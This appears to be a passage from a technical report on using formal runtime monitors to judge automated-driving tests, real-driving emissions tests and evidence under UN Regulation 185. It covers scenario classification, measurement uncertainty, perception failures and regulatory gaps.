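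A tester who has the recorded movement should therefore use it to decide whether a collision was preventable, even if the scenario began as a short list of parameters. The pass criterion also needs care. In some of de Gelder and Op den Camp's simulations, the car cutting in hit the automated vehicle from the side without ever being in front of it, so there was no time to collision to calculate. A monitor that checked only whether the time to collision stayed above one second would have passed these runs despite the crash.

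## Checking recorded drives

In a simulation campaign, the test team chooses the scenarios before the function drives. The team can instead record the function driving, then have software find the scenarios in the recording and judge each one. Schallau, Schmid and colleagues tried this with three model cars at TU Dortmund University (*Post-hoc Scenario-based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, 2025). With this method, the team doesn't have to design and stage every test, but it gets only the scenarios that happen to occur, and its monitors have to work with measurements instead of a simulator's exact values.

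### Thirty laps in eight minutes

The cars, each 40 cm long and built to one-tenth scale, drove round an oval track as a platoon with a target speed of 3 m/s. Each car followed the one ahead at a distance that grew with speed, using the position, speed and steering data that the car ahead broadcast. A motion-capture system with fixed cameras supplied the cars' positions. The platoon completed 30 laps in about eight minutes.

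All messages carried time stamps, so the group could sort them into a single sequence. Each message updated the state of the platoon, and values it did not contain stayed unchanged. RoadLogic also treats values as constant between samples. The resulting sequence had 377,568 entries, almost 800 per second.

An open-source program called STARS then divided the sequence into segments. Since the platoon's controller works mainly through acceleration, the group made a cut wherever a car changed from accelerating to braking or back. Neighbouring segments overlap while the acceleration is between −0.4 and +0.4 m/s², so the moments around a change belong to both, while hard braking belongs to only one. The second car's drive produced 673 segments and the third car's 622, or a new one every 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. The group left out the first car because it had no real car to follow.

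The program classifies the segments using a tree of features. One main branch describes a car's situation, and the other describes what the car does.

| Branch | Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Part of the track | Top straight, bottom straight, wide curve, tight curve |
| Situation | Section of that part | Entering, middle, exiting |
| Situation | Distance to the car ahead | Under 1.5 m, 1.5–3 m, over 3 m |
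| Situation | Speed | Under 2 m/s, 2–2.75 m/s, over 2.75 m/s |
| Manoeuvre | Acceleration | Strong or weak acceleration, strong or weak braking |
| Manoeuvre | Steering | None, slight, hard |

Each value except the position on the track has its own formula in temporal logic. A segment counts as "hard steering" if the steering angle exceeds 10° even once, but as "over 2.75 m/s" only if the car drives that fast for at least half of the recorded instants. The segment's scenario is the combination of its values, for example leaving the wide curve slowly, far behind the car ahead, with slight steering and strong acceleration.

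These definitions leave some data unclassifiable. For example, a car that spends 40% of a segment in one speed range and 30% in each of the others has no speed class. The Dortmund group is now studying how such data affect the results.

### Two formulas and what they caught

The monitors use the same logic as the classification. The simplest one sets a limit on braking, because a car that brakes hard in a platoon endangers the one behind it:

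always ( acceleration > −3 m/s² )

Another monitor checks a rule from a European standard for the short radio messages in which vehicles report their position and speed. In the version for the model cars, a car must send a new message whenever its speed has changed by more than 0.05 m/s since the last one. The formula compares speeds at two moments, so the logic includes an operator that saves a value. At each message, the monitor saves the current speed as v₀. Once |v₀ − v| reaches 0.05 m/s, the next message must arrive within 5 ms. If the recording ends before then, the formula does not count a missing message as a violation.

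The cars broke the braking limit 64 times, about twice per lap. They did so in seven of the track's twelve sections, mostly in or just before the tight curve. The group found from the data that the cars entered this curve fast, ran wide and braked hard to stay on the track. Three times, the third car lost contact with the car ahead and almost left the track as it cut across the curve. Each car was copying the path of the car ahead without adapting it to the track, an explanation that further simulations confirmed.

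The message rule failed 126 times because of a previously unknown bug. The programmer had left out the absolute value, so the code sent a message only when the speed rose by 0.05 m/s. When a car slowed down, the difference was negative, and the code did not send the message that the car behind relies on to keep its distance. Another rule, which requires a message after every 0.4 m of travel, limited the delay. A car braking at 3 m/s² from full speed covers that distance in about 0.14 s, but in that time it slows by more than 0.4 m/s, over eight times the change that should trigger a message.

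The engineers could see from the classification that the violations clustered at one place, and look for something that the cars did there. Without it, they would have had only a list of 64 times at which a car braked too hard, one every seven or eight seconds. The classification could also narrow down the search for the message bug. If all the failures fall into braking segments, the sign of the speed change is an obvious thing to check.

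A count of failures can mislead an engineer who does not know how often each scenario occurred. The two following cars drove through the tight curve about 60 times between them. If they braked too hard most of those times and rarely elsewhere, the curve is very probably the cause. Schallau and colleagues report how many violations occurred in each section but not how many segments there passed the check.

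They also chose many of the thresholds from their own experience, and two of these are inconsistent. The minimum distance to the car ahead, which represents the stopping distance, is (0.36 · v)² metres, with v in metres per second. This corresponds to braking at about 3.9 m/s², which is harder than the braking monitor allows. At 3 m/s, a car braking at the permitted 3 m/s² needs 1.5 m to stop, but the distance monitor requires only 1.17 m.

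The experiment shows that monitors can find real faults in recorded drives, but it does not show what share of the faults they find. The group plans to measure this by deliberately inserting faults.

### Scenarios that never occurred

Because the tree fixes the possible values, the program can also work out which combinations are missing from a recording. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car at a T-junction. The car either turns left or goes straight on, with or without oncoming traffic, and with or without a pedestrian crossing the road. These three yes-or-no features give 2³ = 8 classes. A recording that contains only one class covers 12.5% of them, and the program can list the other seven. The tree also rules out impossible combinations, such as overtaking on a single-lane road.

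For the platoon, the values in the table combine to 4 · 3 · 3 · 3 · 4 · 3 = 1,296 classes. The recording has only 1,295 segments, so it could not have covered every class even if each segment had belonged to a different one, and 30 laps of one oval are bound to be repetitive. Schallau and colleagues do not report how many classes occurred. They want to use the missing classes to generate simulations and plan routes for real drives. Someone first has to decide which classes are missing because the recording was short and which can hardly occur at all, such as those with hard steering in the middle of a straight.

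A recording can easily miss rare classes by chance. Suppose one segment in a thousand belongs to a certain class and the segments are independent. A recording of 1,295 segments then has a 27% chance of containing none from that class. The team needs 2,995 segments for a 95% chance of at least one, by the same formula that gives 275 million miles for fatal accidents. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) extends this calculation to all categories at once.

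High coverage can still give false confidence, because it accounts only for the features that experts put into the tree. If a dog had run onto the Dortmund track, the program would have sorted the segment into one of its usual classes, since none of the features describes animals.

### Situations missing from a catalogue

*Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations* (Saxena, Grundt and colleagues, 2025), from a DLR group, proposes a way to detect unfamiliar situations while a car is driving. It describes known situations with spatial views, the sketches that make up a Traffic Sequence Chart. If the current situation matches no view in the catalogue, it is novel, and the car records its sensor data until a known situation returns. A car with radar, cameras and laser scanners (lidar) produces about 5 GB per second, or 18 TB per hour, so recording only novel situations can save a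 lot of storage. The recordings might also help a manufacturer that has to report events after approval.

In an example from Saxena and colleagues, a car collects data on a two-lane motorway. The catalogue is empty at first, so the car records everything. After the first day, experts review the data and add three views: the car alone in the left lane, the car alone in the right lane, and another car in the left lane at least 50 m behind. They ran the monitor in the CARLA simulator with the empty catalogue and with the extended one, but have yet to test it on larger sets of simulated and real data.

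An engineer can easily understand these verdicts, because each known situation has a sketch. But a view may cover more than the experts intended. The three views in the example describe only positions, so a car approaching from behind at 250 km/h still counts as known when it is 60 m away. The views also apply to single instants, so familiar situations in an unusual order do not count as novel. The group intends to extend the method to sequences.

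Some mistakes in a formula are easier to notice than others. The formula printed for the right-lane view uses the edges of the left lane, apparently by accident. With it, the car would keep recording an empty right lane as novel, and the experts would soon notice the useless data. If a view is too broad, however, the car never records the situations the experts needed to see, so they have no data from which to discover the mistake.

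### When the measurement cannot decide

The motion-capture system measured so precisely that Schallau and colleagues could treat its values as exact. They point out that real vehicle sensors are less certain and that the study's results may not carry over. For example, their distance rule requires a gap of at least about 1.17 m at 3 m/s. If a sensor with an error of up to 5 cm measures a gap of 1.20 m, the true gap is between 1.15 and 1.25 m, so it is unclear whether the car broke the rule. Errors in speed can matter even more, since the minimum rises to 1.25 m at 3.1 m/s.

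As with sampling, the tester could add a margin, here by passing only measured gaps above 1.22 m, and accept some false alarms. Alternatively, the monitor could return "inconclusive". In *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic*, Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2022) base the usual three verdicts on every true course of events that could have produced the measurements, rather than on every way the run could continue. A case may therefore still be inconclusive when the run ends.

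Finkbeiner and colleagues also require that the monitor return "inconclusive" only when the measurements leave the question open, because a monitor that always returned this verdict would never be wrong but would be useless. To achieve this, they distinguish the offset of a badly calibrated sensor, which is the same in every reading, from random noise, which changes from one reading to the next.

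Suppose a car drives at exactly 3 m/s and must keep a gap of between 1.17 m and 3.75 m. Its sensor can be wrong by up to 5 cm, of which up to 4 cm is a fixed offset and up to 1 cm is noise. The sensor reads 1.14 m at one moment and 3.78 m at another. Either reading on its own is inconclusive. If the first gap was long enough, the sensor read at least 3 cm too short, so its offset makes readings at least 2 cm too short. If the second gap was short enough, the offset makes readings at least 2 cm too long. A fixed offset cannot do both, so the car broke the rule at least once, though the readings don't show when.

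Keeping track of the offset can also show that a car met the requirement. Suppose the monitor calculates the gap from the positions of both cars, measured by the same system with the errors just described. If it gives each position a range of ±5 cm, the ranges add up, and a measured gap of 1.20 m could really be between 1.10 and 1.30 m. But if the offset is the same for both cars, it cancels out when the monitor subtracts one position from the other. Only the noise remains, so the true gap is between 1.18 and 1.22 m, and the verdict is "satisfied". *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) presents RLola, a monitoring language that does this by carrying each unknown error through the calculation as a symbol.

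This precision takes computing time. The exact method for complete recordings runs a solver on the whole drive, and the solver failed to finish within an hour on a road drive of about 5,500 events. The platoon's recording is almost 70 times as long. A tester could give the solver one segment at a time, but the solver would then treat the offset as unknown again in each segment and lose some of the information that makes the method precise. For monitoring during a drive, *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) limits the memory by merging error symbols, which widens the possible ranges slightly and can cause false alarms.

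Testers should also check how a tool treats doubtful cases. While a system is running, RLola avoids inconclusive verdicts by raising an alarm only if a chosen share of the possible range, for example 65%, lies beyond the limit. For the 1.20 m gap with an error of 5 cm, at most a fifth of the range lies below the minimum, so RLola would not raise an alarm. The solver for complete recordings accepts a drive if at least one possible true course of events meets the requirements, so it would accept this gap too. Accepting doubtful cases may be reasonable for finding faults during development. In an approval test, the tester should also check whether any possible course of events breaks the requirements, as the 2022 method does.

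Time stamps also have errors. If a message arrives 6 ms after a change in speed and the clocks are accurate only to 2 ms, the monitor cannot determine whether the car met the 5 ms limit. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) applies the same approach to time, treating the delay as an unknown constant plus a fluctuating part.

### Judging a car by its own perception

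These methods assume that the sensor detected the object but measured it imprecisely. A car's perception can also miss an object, and a monitor that relies on the same data will then miss the danger too.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a car approaches a stationary one. A tracking program keeps a list of objects from one camera image to the next, but it drops the stationary car after the detector misses it in nine consecutive images. Five more misses lead to a crash. During those last five images, a monitor that reads the list detects no vehicle in the lane. The Munich distance formula applies only when there is a vehicle in front, so on this data the car would satisfy it until the collision.

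A perception system can perform well on average and still miss a vehicle that the car then hits. In a scenario from *EPSM* (2025), a car approaches a junction without detecting another vehicle coming from the left, and the two collide. A common measure of detection quality, on which 1 is perfect, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the system handles the rest of the scene well. The DLR catalogue has a similar weakness, because if a vehicle goes undetected, an unfamiliar situation can look like the familiar one of driving alone.

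One safeguard is to compare two sensors. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) check whether camera and lidar report the same objects in the safety-relevant area around the car. They tried this on a model car in a laboratory. A later version, *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), calculates the area from the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance, and compares each object's type, distance and size. Both monitors work while the car is driving, but a tester could run the same comparison on a recording and mark the doubtful passages before any other monitor evaluates them.

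The comparison fails when both sources miss the same object. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a real drive at 25 mph in which a person partly hid a stop sign. The early predictions showed a "consensus on non-detection", so a check for disagreement alone would not have flagged the error.

A tester can also look for impossible or inconsistent perceptions. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, wrote formulas for this. One requires the system to assign each new object a type within a second and then keep it. In a short series of images from a public data set, a detector broke this rule when it relabelled a cyclist as a pedestrian. They also point to the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian. Several sensors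 had detected her, but the system did not classify her consistently and so could not predict her path. Testers can use a formula to detect this kind of inconsistency without knowing the pedestrian's true position, but they cannot use it to find a pedestrian who left no trace in the data.

The safest solution for a test drive is a second source of positions that the driving function does not use, such as satellite receivers on the other vehicles or a drone overhead. The positions in the Dortmund experiment were very accurate but not independent, because the cars steered by the same motion-capture system that supplied the monitors. If that system had placed every car 20 cm too far to the left, the cars would have driven 20 cm too far to the right, and the lane-position monitor would have reported them as centered.

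TU Dortmund planned to use the method in real traffic in 2025 and 2026 with a cargo bike carrying lidar, cameras and satellite positioning. Only the bike's own sensors record the other road users, so the monitors will not be able to detect a car that those sensors miss unless the team adds an outside reference.

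## Road emissions tests written as a monitor

European law already requires an approval test, the Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test, that takes place in ordinary traffic and that a program can judge from the recording. It measures a car's exhaust emissions during a drive of 90 to 120 minutes. The law sets numerical criteria for which drives count and limits on how much the car may emit.

The EU introduced the road test in 2017, after some manufacturers had programmed cars to recognise the older laboratory test. A road test has no fixed speed profile for the software to recognise. *Verification, Testing, and Runtime Monitoring of Automotive Exhaust Emissions* (Hermanns, Biewer and colleagues, 2018) describes how the software worked in a Volkswagen Sharan built in 2013. It compared the distance driven with stored profiles, one of which matched the laboratory cycle. The exhaust cleaning worked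 properly only while the car stayed within a profile. A car driven through the same cycle 5 km/h slower left the profile in under three minutes.

### Which drives count

The tester attaches portable measuring equipment to the exhaust pipe. The drive starts with an urban part, then has a rural part and a motorway part. To calculate the urban, rural and motorway shares, the evaluation assigns each second of the drive to one of the three classes by speed alone.

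| | Urban | Rural | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 60 km/h | Over 60, up to 90 km/h | Over 90 km/h |
| Share of total distance | 29–44% | 23–43% | 23–43% |
| Minimum distance | 16 km | 16 km | 16 km |
| Further conditions | Stationary for 6–30% of the time; average speed 15–40 km/h | None | Over 100 km/h for at least 5 minutes |

The top speed is 145 km/h, although the car may reach 160 km/h for up to 3% of the motorway time. The start and end of the route may differ in altitude by no more than 100 m.

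The regulation also excludes unusually aggressive or gentle driving. For every second in which the car accelerates, the evaluation multiplies speed by acceleration. Within each speed class, the 95th percentile of these products must not exceed a limit that depends on the average speed. At an average rural speed of 70 km/h, the limit is 0.136 · 70 + 14.44, or about 24 m²/s³. A car travelling at 70 km/h reaches this value by accelerating at 1.2 m/s². Another formula sets a minimum amount of acceleration.

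These values come from Regulation (EU) 2017/1151, the basis for the monitors described below. New car types have had to meet the Euro 7 rules since 29 November 2026, and all other new cars, except those from small manufacturers, must meet them a year later. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025), the Euro 7 road test follows UN Regulation 168 with some changes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1764* (2026) refers to amendments to Regulation 168 published in June 2026. Anyone building a monitor for a new car type now has to check every value against these texts.

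### The rural share as a stream

In 2018, three computer scientists at Saarland University translated the conditions into Lola, a language for calculating with streams. A stream is a sequence of values that grows during the drive. Members of the group later rewrote them in RTLola, an extension of Lola that can handle data arriving at different times. Input streams carry measurements such as speed, and output streams carry values calculated from them. A trigger raises an alarm when a given condition becomes true.

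*On the road with RTLola* (Biewer, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2023) gives the calculation for the rural share. The table shows this calculation for four seconds of invented data.

| Stream | Calculation | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Input | 54 km/h | 72 km/h | 90 km/h | 108 km/h |
| Rural | 60 < speed ≤ 90 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distance in this second | Speed / 3.6 · 1 s | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m | 30 m |
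| Total distance | Sum of all distances | 15 m | 35 m | 60 m | 90 m |
| Rural distance | Sum of rural distances | 0 m | 20 m | 45 m | 45 m |
| Rural share | Rural / total distance | 0% | 57% | 75% | 50% |

At the end of the drive, the value in the last row must be between 23% and 43%. Streams suit such rules better than the temporal logics in earlier sections, which describe what holds at particular moments and cannot easily express totals or percentiles.

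Other streams calculate the emissions. If a car emits 30 g of exhaust per second and the exhaust contains 100 parts per million of nitrogen oxides (NOx), it emits about 4.8 mg of NOx per second. At 72 km/h the car takes 50 seconds to drive a kilometre, so it emits 238 mg/km. The trigger reports a violation only if the drive is valid and the average exceeds the limit. If the drive is invalid, the emissions do not count and the tester has to repeat the drive. The monitor thus checks the scenario separately from the system under test, as a simulation campaign should.

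At each moment of the drive, the monitor evaluates it as if it had just ended. Its verdict on validity can therefore change several times between minute 90 and minute 120, unlike the final verdicts defined at the start. The monitor immediately reports a few irreparable faults, such as driving faster than 160 km/h, but it misses others. For example, it does not calculate that a driver who still needs 3 km of motorway after 119 minutes would have to drive at 180 km/h to cover them by minute 120.

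### From a small computer to a phone

The 2018 monitor ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, and used about $100 of hardware. It read the car's own NOx sensor through the diagnostic port that mechanics use. Hermanns and colleagues first tested it on recordings of genuine RDE tests made with portable equipment. They report that it calculated the results correctly but don't say how many recordings they used.

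They then drove an Audi A7, a model known to inject less urea, the liquid that removes NOx from the exhaust, when its urea tank was nearly empty. The car emitted 68 mg/km of NOx with a full tank and 187 mg/km with an almost empty one. The second figure is above the later road limit of 168 mg/km, but no road limit applied to this car because it was approved under older rules. The ratio between the two figures is stronger evidence than either figure alone, because a sensor that always reads too high or too low by the same factor would not change it.

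In *RTLola on Board* (2021), Biewer, Finkbeiner and colleagues moved the monitor to an Android app called LolaDrives. The user plugs an adapter costing about €10 into the diagnostic port, and the app shows during the drive which conditions still need attention. By 2023 the group had reported six drives in two Audi A6 diesel cars.

| Drive | Valid? | NOx | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 car, first | Yes | 215 mg/km | 168 mg/km |
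| 2020 car, second | No: too little acceleration in the urban part | 100 mg/km | 168 mg/km |
| 2021 car, first | No: too little acceleration in the urban part | 23 mg/km | 120 mg/km |
| 2021 car, second | No: adapter failed, too little motorway | 27 mg/km | 120 mg/km |
| 2021 car, third | No: altitude difference over 100 m | 101 mg/km | 120 mg/km |
| 2021 car, fourth | Yes | 30 mg/km | 120 mg/km |

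Biewer and colleagues call the first result a violation of the regulation, but stress that the app's results are legally only indications. Their caution is justified because nobody had calibrated the car's sensor, and if the measurement was 28% too high, the car was within the limit.

The 2021 paper gives the opposite reason for rejecting the second drive, that the driving dynamics were above the permitted maximum. The NOx figure for the urban part of the drive also changed, from 102 to 111 mg/km, although the average for the whole drive hardly changed. To make a calculation repeatable, a test organisation has to keep the recording together with the exact version of the program used to evaluate it.

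Four of the six earlier drives were invalid, even though experts had planned them and the app guided the driver. *LolaPrompts* (Navaratnarajah, Armony and colleagues, 2025) added spoken instructions to the app and had six volunteers drive once with it and once with only simple aids such as a timer and a map. Three of the six drives with the app were valid, compared with none without it. All six drives without the app broke the rule on urban dynamics, which in the group's experience often happens when people drive too smoothly. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which drive most volunteers did first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

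### Where the text and the formulas differ

Biewer and colleagues call formalising the regulation a major undertaking, but they consider its text well suited to the task and find the match between its paragraphs and their streams mostly obvious. They report no serious ambiguity. However, a list of questions and answers from the Joint Research Centre (2017), the European Commission's scientific service, shows that people who applied the rules found some passages unclear. The answers are not legally binding.

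One question was how long the "short periods" may last in which a driver on the rural part slows to urban speed, for example to cross a village. The answer gives no number and refers instead to the shares of the total distance. The monitor also uses these shares, so it needs no limit on the length of the short periods. But the published streams classify driving by speed alone and would count a motorway traffic jam as urban driving, while according to the Joint Research Centre the urban part should take place on urban roads. The Centre also says that the three parts must come in the prescribed order, whereas Biewer and colleagues describe starting with the urban part as merely advisable.

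The calculation also differs. The Joint Research Centre states that a car must meet the emission limit both in the urban part and over the whole drive, whereas the trigger published in 2023 checks only the whole drive. A car with high emissions in town could therefore pass when it should fail.

The rule on aggressive driving also appears in two versions. The 2018 formula calculates the 95th percentile using only the seconds in which the car accelerates at 0.1 m/s² or more, as the regulation requires. The excerpt printed in 2023 omits this filter and uses every second in the speed class. If a car accelerates for 300 of 1,000 rural seconds, the first version allows 15 seconds above the limit and the second allows 50. The full program may well contain the filter, but a reader who copied the excerpt would accept much more aggressive drives.

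Biewer and colleagues suggest that legislators write such rules in a formal language from the start. Everyone would then have the same formula, and a program could check it for contradictions, but the formula could still be wrong. The Joint Research Centre confirms that the 2016 regulation's formula for correcting measurements for moisture was wrong and that the 2017 regulation replaced it.

### Who uses which software

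The Saarland monitors are research tools, and approval tests use other methods and programs. In 2017 the regulation allowed the emissions of a valid drive to be evaluated either by averaging them over overlapping windows or by sorting them by engine power. The manufacturer could choose the method and had to meet the limits with only that one. In its answers, the Joint Research Centre discusses a program for each method, EMROAD and CLEAR. Hermanns and colleagues write that testers usually relied on proprietary software whose source code outsiders could not inspect.

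An official method does not prevent simple errors in using the software. EMROAD version 5.96 required one value per second. If a tester gave it a recording with ten values per second, it treated the trip as ten times longer than it was. The distance formula printed for RTLola is also written for one value per second. At ten values per second, it would leave the rural share unchanged but accept 1.6 km of motorway as 16 km. The qualification of evaluation software for approval would have to cover such errors.

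LolaDrives could not replace the official measurement even if its formulas were perfect, because it calculates the exhaust flow from the data of the car's engine computer, the only source it has. For type approval, the tester must measure the flow with a flow meter and may not calculate it from that data.

No approval authority appears to have adopted a formal monitor of this kind. Navaratnarajah and colleagues were still planning further tests before offering their app to the public. Euro 7 requires cars to monitor their own emissions with built-in sensors and to warn of serious faults, but it lets manufacturers choose how to calculate the warning instead of prescribing a public formula.

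### From exhaust to driving behaviour

An approval test for automated driving could copy much of this arrangement, in which the rule is public, the drive is recorded, and anyone with both can repeat the calculation and dispute the result. The cut-in formula in Regulation 157 is already precise enough to be used this way.

The measurements are harder to copy. An RDE tester measures only at one exhaust pipe, using instruments that are independent of the car. Judging following distances in the same way would require independent position measurements for every nearby vehicle, which are rarely available outside a test track.

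Emission limits also differ from safety limits because they apply to an average, so clean kilometres make up for dirty ones. In the 2020 Audi's valid drive, the rural part produced more than twice as much NOx per kilometre as the urban part, but the trigger depended only on the total. Safe driving does not make up for a collision, so a driving monitor has to find the worst moments. A single wrong measurement can affect these far more than it affects an average over 84 km.

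In the emissions test, a person drives and the exhaust system is under test. Rejecting an aggressive drive protects the manufacturer from an unfair result. With an automated driving function, the driving is under test. A rule that excluded runs with hard acceleration or braking would remove some of the failures the test should find. The conditions for a valid run could cover the route, the weather and the other vehicles, but not the function's response to them.

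Legislators also argued over the NOx limit, but once set, it applied regardless of what other drivers did. Whether a gap of 20 m is dangerous, harmless or another driver's fault, however, depends on the vehicles' speeds and on who moved into the lane. Some of the legal terms for such cases are also still unsettled.

Manufacturers can tune vehicles to a public rule, as the Sharan's stored profiles show. The RDE test reduces this risk by publishing the conditions without fixing the exact drive. An authority could do the same for automated driving by publishing the formulas and choosing the concrete scenarios itself, shortly before the test.

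## The UN regulation of 2026 and where monitors could fit

The UN's new rules on automated driving systems supply few formulas, unlike the law that governs the emissions test. They mainly require manufacturers to argue that a system is safe and to support the argument with evidence. WP.29, the UN forum in which governments agree on vehicle regulations, adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States support them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

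### One set of rules in two legal forms

Countries admit vehicles to their roads in different ways, so WP.29 adopted two parallel texts. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the first as UN Regulation 185.

| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Official text | ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137, amended in June | ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139, amended in June |
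| Written for | Countries with type approval | Also countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles |
| Vehicles | Cars, buses, vans, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles | Passenger and goods vehicles |
| Takes effect | About 30 January 2027 | When a country adopts it in its own law |

Under the treaty, Regulation 185 counts as adopted and enters into force six months after the member countries are notified, unless more than a fifth of them object within that time. The United Nations (2026) notified them on 30 July 2026. UN News expected the process to take only about a month.

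A guidance document will explain the requirements and give examples of suitable evidence, without adding obligations. In September 2026 GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles, sent it on for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The version for the November session is dated 13 November. Regulation 185 will probably apply for about two months before WP.29 can adopt the guidance, so the first applicants may have to work from a draft.

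### What a manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer needs a safety management system, which is the set of responsibilities and procedures it uses to find and control risks throughout the life of the automated driving system. The rules require an audit of the safety management system. If the manufacturer uses monitors, the safety management system is a sensible place to specify who may change a formula or a threshold. Otherwise, an engineer could turn failed runs into passes by lowering a required gap from 2 s to 1.8 s.

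The manufacturer must also submit a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the whole driving task. A one-page overview from Japan's transport ministry, MLIT's *レベル３、４自動運転に関する国際基準* (2026), describes the safety case as made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the global text, *ADS* (2026).

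Each test environment must meet credibility criteria. The June amendments to the global text, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. A toolchain is the set of programs and models used in a simulated test, such as those for the road, the sensors, the tyres and the other drivers. If the tyre model is valid only on dry roads, a monitor's verdict on a wet-road run is unreliable even if the monitor works correctly. A second monitor could flag every run that leaves the documented scope, much like the alerts on simulation validity proposed in 2024.

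After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles and report to the authorities. The vehicles need a data storage system that records safety-relevant data.

### Few official formulas

In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced*, 2026). The law firm Sidley calls this a "safety assurance" approach in its commentary *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

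This leaves little for an official monitor to check. The general standard is a competent and careful human driver, as in Regulation 157, which offers two computable models of such a driver. A July 2026 proposal for the new rules' guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, without presuming that any one approach is better. One manufacturer could simulate a reference driver, while another could define good behaviour directly. Even the two models in Regulation 157 can give different results for the same cut-in, so "satisfied" could mean different things in two applications.

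A system that cannot continue driving must bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the text specifies when this is necessary but not how to do it or what the end state must be. Under the proposed guidance, the vehicle is expected to be fully stopped with the parking brake applied, and the possible outcomes given are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder and driving to the nearest parking spot. A monitor can easily check that the car is stationary with its brake on, but it needs a written rule to check whether stopping in a motorway lane was acceptable when the shoulder was free.

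The May draft of the June amendments confirmed a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² in a table entry on this fallback. But the amendments replaced provisional values in another table with examples.

Even basic terms are still under discussion. In May the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision. The draft already listed animal behaviours in an annex, so a manufacturer cannot ignore a deer. But if a formula required a minimum distance from every "other road user", a monitor would apply it to the deer only if the definition included animals.

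Another problem, according to a British paper from September 2026, is that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). An engineer who wants to formalise the regulation has to decide whether to translate the requirements or the assessment provisions.

Under this approach, a manufacturer can still offer a monitor's verdicts as evidence. A safety case needs evidence for its claims, and someone has to decide what counts as success in each test. Writing the criterion as a formula makes that decision explicit. An assessor can dispute a gap of 24 m at 30 m/s, but can do little with the statement that a car "kept an appropriate distance".

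The drafters also had good reasons not to prescribe formulas. The rules have to cover both a slow shuttle in a town and a lorry on a motorway, and the group that maintains them must keep its proposals performance-based and technology-neutral. Fixed limits would also invite manufacturers to tune their vehicles to them, as happened with emissions. Monitors suit technology-neutral rules because they check a vehicle's behaviour and need no access to its software. This would help with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan has raised concerns about these systems, including that it is hard to see how they reach decisions and to reproduce their behaviour, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A monitor doesn't need to see how a system reaches decisions, but it can't make the behaviour reproducible. If the same scenario can produce different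 runs, a single verdict is weak evidence and the tester has to repeat the run.

The second side has the better reading of what the rules permit, but the first is right about the extra work for assessors. Under Regulation 157, an assessor can compare a manufacturer's cut-in formula with the official one, whereas under Regulation 185 the assessor has to judge whether each manufacturer's formula is a good one. The range of possible formulas is wide. Published thresholds for following distance run from 24 m to 198 m for the same two cars.

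Shared formulas could still develop. A successor to the drafting group holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver proposals. Its agenda includes consistency between requirements and assessments. A task force on exchanging information about scenarios starts work on 17 December. If countries agreed on formal descriptions of common scenarios, monitors could at least check in the same way everywhere whether a planned cut-in took place.

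### Verdicts in the safety case

A monitor could first be useful in the manufacturer's own evidence. The table shows an invented excerpt from a safety case for a motorway system.

| Part | Content | What an assessor may ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | After a cut-in, the system restores a safe distance within three seconds. | Why three seconds, and why this distance? |
| Argument | The system does so in cut-ins that represent those in its operational design domain. | Which cut-ins are missing? |
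| Evidence | A monitor returned "satisfied" for 10,000 simulated runs and 200 runs on a track. | Did the cut-ins happen, and are the verdicts right? |

The monitor contributes only to the last row, though its formula also makes the claim precise. The manufacturer still has to justify the three seconds and the choice of cut-ins by other means.

If the runs are independent and representative, 200 passes show with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than 1.5% of such cut-ins, while 10,000 simulated passes lower that limit to 0.03%. Most of the statistical evidence therefore comes from the simulation, and the manufacturer has to show that the simulation can be trusted.

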